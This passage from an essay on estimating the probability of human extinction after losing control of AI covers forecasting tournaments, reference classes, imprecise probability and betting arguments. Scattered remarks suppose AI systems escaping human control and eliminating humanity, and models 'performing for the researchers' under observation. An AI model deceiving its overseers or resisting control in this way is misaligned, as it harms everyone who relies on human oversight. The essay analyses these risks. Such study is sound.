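| Extinct; not extinct | 1/2 |
| Extinct; disempowered; flourishing | 1/3 |
| No survivors; 1 to 9; 10 to 99; and so on up to billions | 1/11 |
| Every exact number of survivors from zero to eight billion | About 1 in 8 billion |

You have no evidence in any row, so you have no basis for choosing which row to use or, therefore, what the probability is.

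Using only yes-or-no questions doesn't solve the problem. If you give extinction, disempowerment and flourishing a 50% chance each, the probabilities of three mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 150%. If you instead gave each of the world's eight billion people an independent 50% chance of survival, you would be almost certain that the number of survivors would be within 200,000 of four billion, which is far too precise a forecast for someone who started with no idea.

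The 50% is easier to defend for bloxors than for extinction. For all you know, "greeblic" means what you would have meant by "not greeblic", so swapping the two changes nothing. With extinction, you know what the words mean, and the two outcomes aren't interchangeable. Only one of the billions of possible numbers of survivors, zero, counts as extinction. But you also know that whatever kills one person in a catastrophe is likely to kill others, so you shouldn't treat all those numbers as equally likely. Once you use facts like these, you are no longer reasoning from total ignorance.

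Alexander shows that he understands this in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, where he explains that the chance of living at the same time as some event depends on what you assume the event is spread evenly over. About 7% of all the humans who have ever lived are alive today, so if talent is spread evenly over people, there is a 7% chance that the greatest playwright in history is one of them. Asteroid strikes are spread over time instead. Eighty years is less than 0.03% of the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed, so a strike equally likely to come in any of those years would be very unlikely to come in your lifetime. For the most important invention so far, he thinks it makes more sense to spread the chances over technological advances. You need to know something about what causes an event before you can choose what to spread it over.

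Someone with no idea what would happen can still make a few comparisons, because logic guarantees them. Extinction can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment, and extinction from an engineered plague can't be more likely than extinction from any cause. But they would have to let P(E|L) be anything from 0 to 1, which is an extreme case of imprecise probability, where a range replaces a single number. In the invented example from the beginning, this left the overall chance of extinction between 0.8% and 20.8%. They could not call extinction after loss of control either remote or probable. How to make choices with only such a range is a question for decision theory.

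### Whether human survival is a small target

Some pessimists think ignorance should worry us more than this. People need breathable air, drinkable water, food and temperatures within a fairly narrow range. Nearly all possible arrangements of the matter on Earth's surface would contain no living people. If nobody were steering events towards human survival, we would need a lot of luck to end up with one of the rare ones that let us live.

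Suppose survival depends on ten conditions and, after humans lose control, each has an independent 50% chance of continuing to hold. The probability that all ten hold is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If each has a 95% chance, the probability is about 60%. The pessimistic result therefore comes from the 50% figure, which again comes from the principle of indifference. It also depends on the assumption of independence. If all ten conditions depended only on whether the AI left the Earth alone, and there was a 50% chance that it would, the probability of survival would be 50%.

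An outcome isn't random just because nobody steers it. Earth's air stayed breathable for millions of years before anyone thought about protecting it, and an AI with no interest in the air might leave it as it is. Almost no arrangements of matter include a working power station, but an AI that needed electricity would make sure there were some. To get from "few arrangements contain people" to "people will probably die", you have to assume that the AI will rearrange the Earth and that it won't protect anyone. Instrumental convergence gives some support to the first assumption, and the second depends on whether the AI has a motive to spare people. Both are claims about what AIs are like, so neither the pessimist nor Cowen can rely on ignorance.

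Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026) lists a similar argument among its reasons for pessimism: value systems like ours are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so an AI will probably end up with some other kind. This would be a strong argument if developers picked an AI's values at random. But they train their models, and training often produces results that are a tiny fraction of what's possible. For example, 26 letters and a space can form about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters, almost none of them English, but language models write English nearly every time someone asks them to because developers trained them on it.

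A pessimist can answer that developers can read a model's sentences but not its values, so training removes only values that lead to bad behaviour under oversight. The disagreement is about which values are common among those that survive training, and counting all possible values doesn't help answer that.

Alexander gives some reasons for hope on this question. Language models seem to have learned a lot about human values, and developers can use feedback from AI systems to train models to act on what they have learned. He also finds hope in the experiments on emergent misalignment. If a model's bad traits are linked so closely that encouraging one brings out the rest, its good traits may be linked too. Developers could then train some of the good traits and get others without thinking of them. But the same links could spread the effects of a mistake in training.

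### Where Cowen and Alexander stand in 2026

Alexander has become somewhat less pessimistic. In *My AI Opinions* he gives a 20% chance of doom, down from the 33% in his reply to Cowen, though the two figures measure slightly different things. The 33% was the chance that AI would cause human extinction. The 20% is the chance that the first AIs to pass a "point of no return" will want to eliminate humanity. Past that point, people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. His P(E|L) should be higher than 20%, because the 20% also covers cases where AIs pass that point but still do whatever they are told, so that people have not lost control.

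If AIs don't eliminate humanity, Alexander gives a 30% chance that humanity's potential will be permanently reduced in some other way, for example under a dictator. Together with his 20% chance that they do eliminate humanity, the total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%. He says the 20% would be 50% if companies did only as much safety work as normal business incentives encourage. He bases these figures on considerations such as whether AIs could solve the alignment problem before they become too powerful to stop, but he admits that he may be attached to 20% partly because it sounds neither too high nor too low. In October 2026 he still argued, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, that the danger is serious. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment.

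Cowen still wants to go ahead, but he now makes much firmer forecasts. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying in May that AI "will not bring mass unemployment" but will change most jobs. *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reports a talk in which he said he expects AI to raise economic growth only from about 2% a year to about 2.5%, because of human bottlenecks. This fits his 2023 view that people can predict the short term imperfectly if he means only the next few years, but if he means the next few decades, he is predicting the kind of thing he said nobody could. Later in the summer he told readers of The Free Press that "not much" could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI.

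None of this means Cowen has withdrawn his 2023 argument, but it does show that he forecasts from causes, as people who worry about AI also try to do. When he dismissed the Citrini scenario, he said very little of it was based on sound macroeconomics. He was objecting to the model behind the forecast, which someone who thought the future was simply unknowable would not have needed to do.

He has also asked people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use, as the journalist Matthew Yglesias reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026). Yglesias answers that most of the investment advice he has had from such people was optimistic, along the lines of "buy Nvidia", and that it paid off well. Their success is some evidence that they understood how quickly AI would grow, but hardly any evidence about what would happen after humans lost control of it. A contract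 that paid £100 if humanity became extinct would be worthless even to someone certain of extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect.

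## Whether a probability for an unprecedented event means anything

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against putting probabilities on AI catastrophe, uses his figure as an example of a good probability. The figure was backed by a count of deaths and checkable against the next year's records. It was also usable, because it could change a decision such as how much to charge for insuring a child's life.

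A probability can have some of Graunt's advantages without the others. This is an objection to step 5 of the sceptic's argument, that a probability somebody gives without any basis means nothing. If a forecaster won't explain her methods but has been right for twenty years, other people can check her numbers even though they can't tell what she bases them on. A surgeon's hunch about a patient with a unique combination of illnesses has little basis and nobody can check it properly, but the patient may still use it to decide whether to have the operation.

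Critics of probabilities for AI catastrophe object to different things. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the existing numbers are unsupported and can't be checked, and that governments shouldn't use them. Cosmos Institute makes the same criticism of the numbers and argues that nobody should use them in expected value calculations. Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper go further and deny that a person needs to have such a number at all.

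### What could back the number

Narayanan and Kapoor say in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that a forecaster can try to convince a doubter with past cases, a theory, or personal judgement.

Insurers estimate your risk of a car accident from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. The choice of past cases matters more for political events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, points out that Greece leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these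 is evidence of whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

That reply is about P(L), the probability of loss of control. P(E|L), the probability of extinction given loss of control, depends mostly on the AI's goals and abilities. Animal extinctions provide a little evidence about those.

An unprecedented event can sometimes have a well-supported probability, because a theory can take the place of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to how often large ones occur. Researchers can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate the energy needed to throw up enough dust to destroy agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this approach for asteroids because the system is purely physical, but say that nothing similar exists for AI. In Greenblatt's estimate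 of extinction after a takeover, only the figure for how much an AI would give up by sparing people comes from physics, and the other inputs are guesses.

Even a good model might be wrong. Suppose a model gives a risk of 1%, but you think there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong, and that the risk would then be 50%. Your overall probability is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.9%, and almost all of it comes from your guesses of 10% and 50%.

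Cosmos Institute adds that calling the probability a personal credence doesn't avoid the problem of choosing which past cases to base it on. It cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that anyone giving a probability to a single event must first decide what kind of event it is. Human extinction caused by AI could be classed as a new technology going wrong or as a change in which species is the most intelligent, and the two classifications lead to very different probabilities.

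But a forecaster can use more than one description of the event. Alexander's two sets of cases gave about 1% for inventions that wiped out humanity and about 93% for species that replaced their predecessors. Someone who gives the inventions nine times as much weight gets 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.93, or about 10%. No record shows that she should use nine rather than three, but other people can dispute her choice, for instance by pointing out that inventions never resisted being switched off. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the lack of a good reference class a matter of degree. A figure like this has much less support than Graunt's, but more than a number picked at random.

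### Whether a track record could check it

A forecaster who can't give good reasons for a probability may still have a record that supports it, but only if the question is like those she has answered before. If she has said 17% about hundreds of such events and about 17% of them happened, her next 17% deserves some trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record on elections gives us no reason to believe her.

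They also argue that you can't tell from ordinary records whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. Their thought experiment uses the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability you gave to whatever happened. If you gave 0.8 to an event that happened, you score ln 0.8, or −0.22, whereas if you gave it 0.1, you score −2.30.

Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability. Forecaster G also knows it but never says less than 1%, so when the true probability is one in a million, G says one in a hundred. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about one question in a hundred falls below 1%, and G loses an average of about 0.000025 points per question. Luck changes both scores far more. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before F was 95% likely to be ahead. With the Brier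 score, which uses the squared error, it would take about a trillion.

These enormous numbers depend on the essay's assumption that F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical wherever they agreed, and most of the luck would cancel. The difference between their scores would then have a standard deviation of about 0.005 per question, and the number of questions needed would be about

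(1.645 × 0.005 / 0.000025)² ≈ 108,000

where 1.645 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence in one direction. Only about 1,100 of those would have true probabilities below 1%, so a contest made up entirely of rare events would need about 1,100 questions. That is a large contest but a possible one. It could expose someone who never goes below 1%, though it still wouldn't show that anyone's figure for extinction was right.

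Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring also pushes estimates up. If you give an event a probability of zero and it happens, your logarithmic score is minus infinity, so they say that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report one near the top of the range. They state this more exactly in a footnote, where they say that the score rewards reporting the mean. If you think a risk is equally likely to be 10% or one in a million, the mean is about 5%. This is well above what most people would call a middle estimate, but it isn't an exaggeration, because in situations like that the event would happen about 5% of the time.

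Cosmos Institute asks what outcome could prove a 30% probability of doom wrong. If humanity survives, the forecaster can point to the other 70%, and if it doesn't, she was right to worry. No single outcome could prove her wrong, but the same is true of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Only many similar forecasts can show that a rain forecaster is unreliable, and we won't have many for extinction.

The essay also says that the only constraint on such a number is that it must be consistent with the person's other beliefs. That constraint can be quite strong once there is evidence. In the formula from the discussion of Greenblatt's estimate, the chance of extinction after a takeover was 1 − 0.912*m*, where *m* was the probability that the AI would give up a small amount of resources to spare people. Someone who puts *m* at 20% should therefore put extinction at about 82%. Suppose researchers then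 run the budget experiments and models keep protecting people even as this takes more of their budget. If she thinks this result is three times as likely if AIs have such a motive as if they don't, Bayes' rule raises *m* to (3 × 0.2) / (3 × 0.2 + 0.8), or about 43%, and extinction falls to about 61%. She would be inconsistent if she stayed at 82%. But the factor of three is also a judgement, and someone who thinks the models were only performing for the researchers would put it close to one.

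### How forecasters have done so far

The largest attempt to get careful estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on the dangers in question and superforecasters, who have good records on questions about the next year or two. They wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter giving 0.25% or less and another quarter giving 12% or more.

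The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds over months of argument, even though they could earn money by persuading others. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from people's general outlook rather than anything about AI.

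Readers of the announcement pointed out that the two groups also differed in who chose to take part. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that takes these risks seriously, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another reader pointed to a more worrying result from a survey of the public, in which estimates of extinction fell by six orders of magnitude when FRI asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages. An FRI employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to both formats. For members of the public, at least, the answer seems to depend more on how the question is asked than on any belief they already held.

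By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and FRI could compare short-term accuracy with views about extinction. The AI questions went badly for both groups, and worse for the superforecasters. The figures below are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

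| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting it to improve faster than it did. Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Combining everyone's forecasts made them much more accurate, but still not clearly better than extending the trend.

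FRI found almost no correlation between how accurate people had been and how likely they thought extinction was, so we can't use their track records to choose between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. Forecasting skill may still matter for long-term questions. A correlation would be hard to find even if there were one, because 38 questions are a noisy measure of skill and nearly everybody in the tournament was good at forecasting. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a proposal for this kind of tournament, acknowledges that long-term debates tend to stall because "we lack reliable ways to weigh clashing claims".

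The errors about AI give some reason to raise the superforecasters' figure, to the extent that they reached it by expecting slow progress. They have since revised their expectations. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The superforecasters' average had risen by 0.39 levels in nine months, and the experts' by 0.20. The superforecasters may still be underestimating the pace of progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups expected the best model at the end of 2026 to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes.

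*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the median expert's probability that by 2100 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That probability is 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then. These probabilities are conditional on how capable AI becomes, not on whether people lose control of it. Someone could accept the 10% and think that loss of control would almost certainly kill everyone, or that it hardly ever would.

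### Forecasting what nobody knows yet

Popper argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by scientific methods, because predicting a discovery in full would mean already having made it. Since discoveries change history, nobody can predict the course of history either. The machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, drawing on Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, apply this argument to forecasts about AI. What happens after humans lose control would depend on what people and AIs discover, so they think a probability assigned to it measures nothing.

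The argument resembles Yampolskiy's proof that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, and it has the same limitation. People can sometimes estimate how likely a discovery is even though they can't describe it in advance. In 2022, nobody knew how to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, but the tournament's participants still gave probabilities for it. The experts said 8.6% and the superforecasters said 2.3%. Both forecasts were poor, which supports Popper's warning about how badly people foresee new knowledge, but the experts' was better, which would not have been possible if the probabilities had measured nothing.

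In *The Credence Assumption*, Masrani attacks the idea that a rational person must have credences at all. People often defend it with Cox's theorem, which shows that degrees of belief must follow the rules of probability if three assumptions hold:

- Every belief has a strength that a single number can express.
- How strongly you believe that a claim is false depends only on how strongly you believe that it is true.
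- How strongly you believe two claims together depends only on how strongly you believe one of them, and how strongly you believe the other given the first.

Masrani rejects the first assumption, that you can compare any two beliefs and say which is stronger or that they are equal. It isn't obvious that you hold "an AI beyond human control would kill everyone" more strongly, less strongly or exactly as strongly as "a coin will land heads twice in a row". He is right that no law of nature requires the assumption. Its defenders usually answer that people reveal something like a credence when they accept or refuse bets, whatever they say about their beliefs.

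Masrani doesn't object to probability as a tool for games of chance or machine learning. For important decisions, he prefers to propose ideas, ask others to criticise them and change course when someone finds a mistake. Following Deutsch, he says that a formula for choosing between options leaves out the most important part of a decision, which is thinking of new options. This is good advice for most of life, and for the years before any loss of control. It helps less in judging what would happen after a loss of control, when people could no longer correct the mistake. Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing that loss has to judge in advance how bad it would be, because they can't try it and learn from the result.

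Liron Shapira, who hosts the interview show *Doom Debates* and asks his guests to put a probability on the risk, defends the practice from a Bayesian point of view. He grants that arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time if everyone agreed that the risk was somewhere between 10% and 90%. But he says that more than a third of his guests either dispute that such a probability makes sense or give a figure like 0.1%, and that their views on policy often follow from this. He thinks the answer may carry only about one bit of information, enough to sort people into two groups, but that this bit matters a great deal. His defence is that the number is useful, not that it is backed or checkable.

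### Using the number in public policy

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting AI risk as an academic activity, and they say it may help companies and other private decision-makers. They mostly agree with Alexander that nothing is wrong in principle with giving probabilities to unique events. But they object when governments use these particular numbers. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people reasons and shouldn't act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it banned companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, for example, those companies could fairly ask where the 10% came from.

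Narayanan and Kapoor add that officials may not know what to do with the number. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist about technology because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower.

A reader of the essay replied that the uncertainty applies to low estimates of the risk as well as high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, and it has no better reference class than the forecasts they reject. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk were high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to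 restrict freedom, which may be a good rule for a democracy, but it doesn't make a low probability better supported than a high one.

Another reader asked what efforts to prevent the event are built into the number. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one, which lets a government see what deflection would be worth. AI risk has no such baseline, because people create the danger and the safeguards together. A figure of 10% might already depend on governments being careful, so it would be wrong if a minister saw it and became less careful. This is less of a problem for P(E|L), because later policy can do little once nobody can regain control. Earlier decisions about training would still affect what the AI wants.

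### What people mean by doom

In September 2026 these figures reached people who had never heard of the debate. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives in a post with more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, supported him and gave his own estimate. The Axios articles *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* and *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected Hubinger's estimate and others, some from earlier years.

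| Person | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction caused by AI |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom", not defined further |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "Doom", not defined further |
| Yann LeCun | None | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |

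Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humans losing control of society. If losing control counts as doom, we can't use a person's figure to work out what they think would happen afterwards. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

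Even a clear figure for extinction reveals little about P(E|L). Suppose someone puts extinction from AI at 10% and thinks it could happen only through loss of control. Her 10% is consistent with thinking that loss of control is 10% likely and certain to kill everyone, or that it is 80% likely and has a one-in-eight chance of killing everyone. The superforecasters' 0.38% is ambiguous in the same way.

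Paul Christiano separated loss of control from mass death when he joined OpenAI's board that month. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to "permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. He gave no number for either claim, but he expressed much more confidence about the loss of control than about the deaths.

### Belief and Plausibility

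In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes asking for more than one number. He argues that a single probability mixes up randomness, such as how a die will land, with ignorance, such as not knowing what is on its faces.

Suppose a die has six faces and you have seen three of them. One has a star and two are blank. Since you know of one star, the evidence supports rolling a star next to the extent of 1/6, which Lohn calls *Belief*. At most four faces could have a star, and he calls this 4/6 the *Plausibility*. The gap between them, 3/6, is your ignorance. If you want a probability, you could estimate 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star.

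In general, let C be your certainty that something will happen, N your certainty that it won't, and I your ignorance, with the three adding up to 1. Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N), which leaves out I. For the die, C is 1/6 and N is 2/6, so the probability is 1/3. This breaks the second assumption of Cox's theorem, because someone who knows your Belief in a star can't work out your Belief in a blank from it.

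Lohn writes about AI catastrophe in general, but his method also suits the question of whether humans would go extinct after losing control of AI. In one of his examples, two witnesses accuse different suspects. If a witness is 80% reliable, her accusation gives you a Belief of 0.8 in the suspect's guilt. The other 20% is not evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness might have named the right suspect by luck.

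Arguments about the aftermath are a bit like those witnesses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you think there is a 30% chance that the pessimists' argument is sound, so that an AI would take everything people need and kill them all. You also think there is a 40% chance that the optimists' argument is sound, so that even a small motive would make the AI spare some people. If you judge the two arguments independently, there are four possibilities:

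| Which argument is sound | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pessimists' | 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Only the optimists' | 0.7 × 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Neither | 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Both, which is impossible | 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.12 |

Lohn describes two ways to deal with the impossible case. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, which gives a Belief in extinction of 0.18 and a Plausibility of 0.72. Dempster's rule removes it and divides the other results by 0.88, which gives 0.20 and 0.68. The probability is about 39% under either rule. Reporting only that figure would hide that about half of the assessment is ignorance.

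The method can also represent the sceptic's position. Someone with no idea what would happen has C = 0, N = 0 and I = 1, so extinction has a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 1. This is different from assigning a probability of 50%, and Lohn's formula for the probability becomes 0/0, which is undefined.

The formula has an odd result when all the evidence points one way. If you have a tiny reason to expect extinction and no reason to expect survival, say C = 0.01 and N = 0, the probability of extinction is 1, even though you are 99% ignorant. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give about 0.5, but that brings back the principle of indifference and its problems.

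Combining experts' estimates makes the problem worse. Lohn gives the example of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32, because each expert adds a separate reason to worry. If the remainder represents certainty that there will be no catastrophe, it is 0.03 or 0.04, depending on the rule used to combine them. The same two estimates can therefore give results that differ by a factor of about ten. Greenblatt and Christiano rely on many of the same arguments, so treating them as independent would count those arguments twice. For experts who have looked at the same evidence, Lohn suggests a kind of averaging instead.

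Lohn admits that Belief and Plausibility are also attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that experts might be less accurate with them than with probabilities, which they have practised more. He recommends that officials keep asking for a probability, then ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

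## Buying or not buying a bet at unknown odds

Suppose someone offers you a 30p ticket that pays £1 if a certain horse wins tomorrow. You have never heard of the horse, and you have one minute to decide. You can say you have no idea what the horse's chances are, but when the minute is up you will either have bought the ticket or not.

If the horse wins with probability *p*, the ticket is worth £*p* on average, so buying it gains you £(*p* − 0.3) on average. The two choices have equal expected value when *p* is 0.3, the break-even probability, and buying is better only if *p* is higher. To choose well, you only need to know whether *p* is above or below 0.3, but neither choice is neutral between those two possibilities.

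Step 6 of the sceptic's argument is that a meaningless number cannot guide a decision. A standard answer is that people who refuse to name a probability still have to choose how much to spend on preventing loss of control, even if they choose zero, and each amount makes sense for some values of P(E|L) and not for others.

You can't avoid choosing whether to buy the ticket, but your choice doesn't show that you have an exact probability in mind. Much of the argument about unknown odds is over whether you should have one.

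### What prices reveal about beliefs

The philosopher Frank Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, argued that the odds a person would accept on a bet can measure how strongly they believe something, and that a few axioms about rational choice imply the laws of probability. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the same idea. Drawing on their work, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) defines your credence in a claim as the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true.

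Betting also gives a reason for credences to obey the laws of probability. Suppose you would pay 60p for a ticket on the horse winning and 60p for a ticket on it not winning. Anyone could sell you both for £1.20, and you would collect only £1 whatever happened. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. To avoid one here, your prices for the two tickets must add up to £1.

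A single choice reveals much less than a full set of prices. If you turn down the horse ticket at 30p, your credence might be 0.29 or zero. You might also have decided by tossing a coin, or you might disapprove of gambling. To find an exact number, someone would have to keep changing the price until you were equally happy to buy or sell the ticket, and there may be no such price.

Suppose a woman can buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if extinction follows loss of control, setting aside for now that nobody could collect on it. She refuses to buy it at 40p, because the probability might be as low as 0.3, and refuses to sell it at 60p, because the probability might be as high as 0.7. Refusing to buy fits a credence of at most 0.4, and refusing to sell fits a credence of at least 0.6, so no single credence fits both. She has an imprecise probability, a range from 0.3 to 0.7, so she buys only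 below 30p and sells only above 70p. The gap between those prices is much like the one between Lohn's Belief and Plausibility.

Someone with a credence of exactly 0.5 would be indifferent to the bet at 50p and would buy it at 49p. The woman with the range still doesn't buy at 49p, or even at 40p, so her credence isn't simply 0.5. She could say 0.5 if you forced her to name a number, but the philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this false precision, because being forced to pick a number doesn't give her a reason for that number.

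### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga describes a stranger in the street who takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It would be odd to insist that the next object has a 54% chance of being toothpaste, and a range such as 10% to 80% seems much more reasonable.

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would have an exact number even here. The woman with the range shows why. If she bought a ticket at 40p and sold one at 60p, she would make 20p whatever happened, but she refuses both trades. His own example has the same prices with larger stakes. Let H be any claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

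- In bet A, you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false.
- In bet B, you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false.

Accepting A is like selling a ticket that pays $25 if H is true for $15, and accepting B is like buying one for $10, so accepting both gains you $5 for certain. Elga tells you in advance that he will offer you A and then immediately B. He assumes that you care only about money and don't change your mind about H in between. You don't have to accept both, since someone who is nearly sure of H would expect to gain more from B alone. But refusing both leaves you $5 worse off than accepting both, whether or not H is true.

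Anyone with an exact credence *p* avoids this mistake. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25*p* dollars, which is positive if *p* is below 0.6. Bet B has an expected value of 25*p* − 10, which is positive if *p* is above 0.4. Every number is below 0.6 or above 0.4, so at least one bet always looks good. For someone whose range is 10% to 80%, the expected values are:

| | If the probability of H is 10% | If it is 80% |
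|---|---|---|
| Bet A | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

Each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so it seems reasonable to turn down A and, a moment later, B.

Elga considers several ways out. The person could use the middle of her range, 45%, but then she would value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, which is as precise as the credence she refused to give. Or refusing A could narrow her range to between 60% and 80%, so that she accepts B. But she would have changed her opinion about the weather without any new evidence, as if putting on a poncho had made her confident of rain. She could also refuse A and plan to accept B. Elga answers that once she has refused A, her possible gains and losses from B are the same as if nobody had offered her A. If she cares only about money, it is hard to see why her plan should matter.

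Defenders of imprecise probability have answered in different ways. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets, because he saw no duty to use the same probability in both decisions. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people who use ranges of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele also point out that a similar argument would show that people can always rank any two goods, such as a career in music and one in medicine, which seems too strong a conclusion.

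Others have looked for a rule that forbids refusing both bets without requiring an exact credence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has acknowledged that at least one such rule exists, although Bradley and Steele think it gives strange advice in other cases. Susanna Rinard's *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015) offers another decision theory in response to Elga's challenge.

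Another, simpler reply to Elga's case is that the person knows B is coming and that she might refuse it. Accepting A now ensures that she won't refuse both, which gives her a reason to accept A that she wouldn't have if it came alone. This reply depends on Elga telling her about both bets in advance. Otherwise, she couldn't have seen that she was giving up a certain $5, and refusing both would no longer be an obvious mistake. The two bets therefore show that someone with a range needs to consider connected choices together, not that she has an exact credence.

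The widest possible range, 0 to 1, has a worse problem for the sceptic, because no amount of evidence can change it. Suppose some new evidence is three times as likely if extinction would follow loss of control as if it wouldn't. By Bayes' rule, a range of 0.1 to 0.8 becomes about 0.25 to 0.92. But probabilities of 0 and 1 stay the same, so a range from 0 to 1 does too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia. A sceptic who says that P(E|L) could be anything from 0 to 1 can therefore learn nothing about it from budget experiments, incidents or any other observation. He can avoid this by excluding only the extremes. If he starts with 0.01 to 0.99, six independent pieces of evidence of that strength move his range to between 0.88 and almost 1. But he then has to explain why he started at 0.01 rather than 0.001, which would have left the bottom of his range at about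 0.42.

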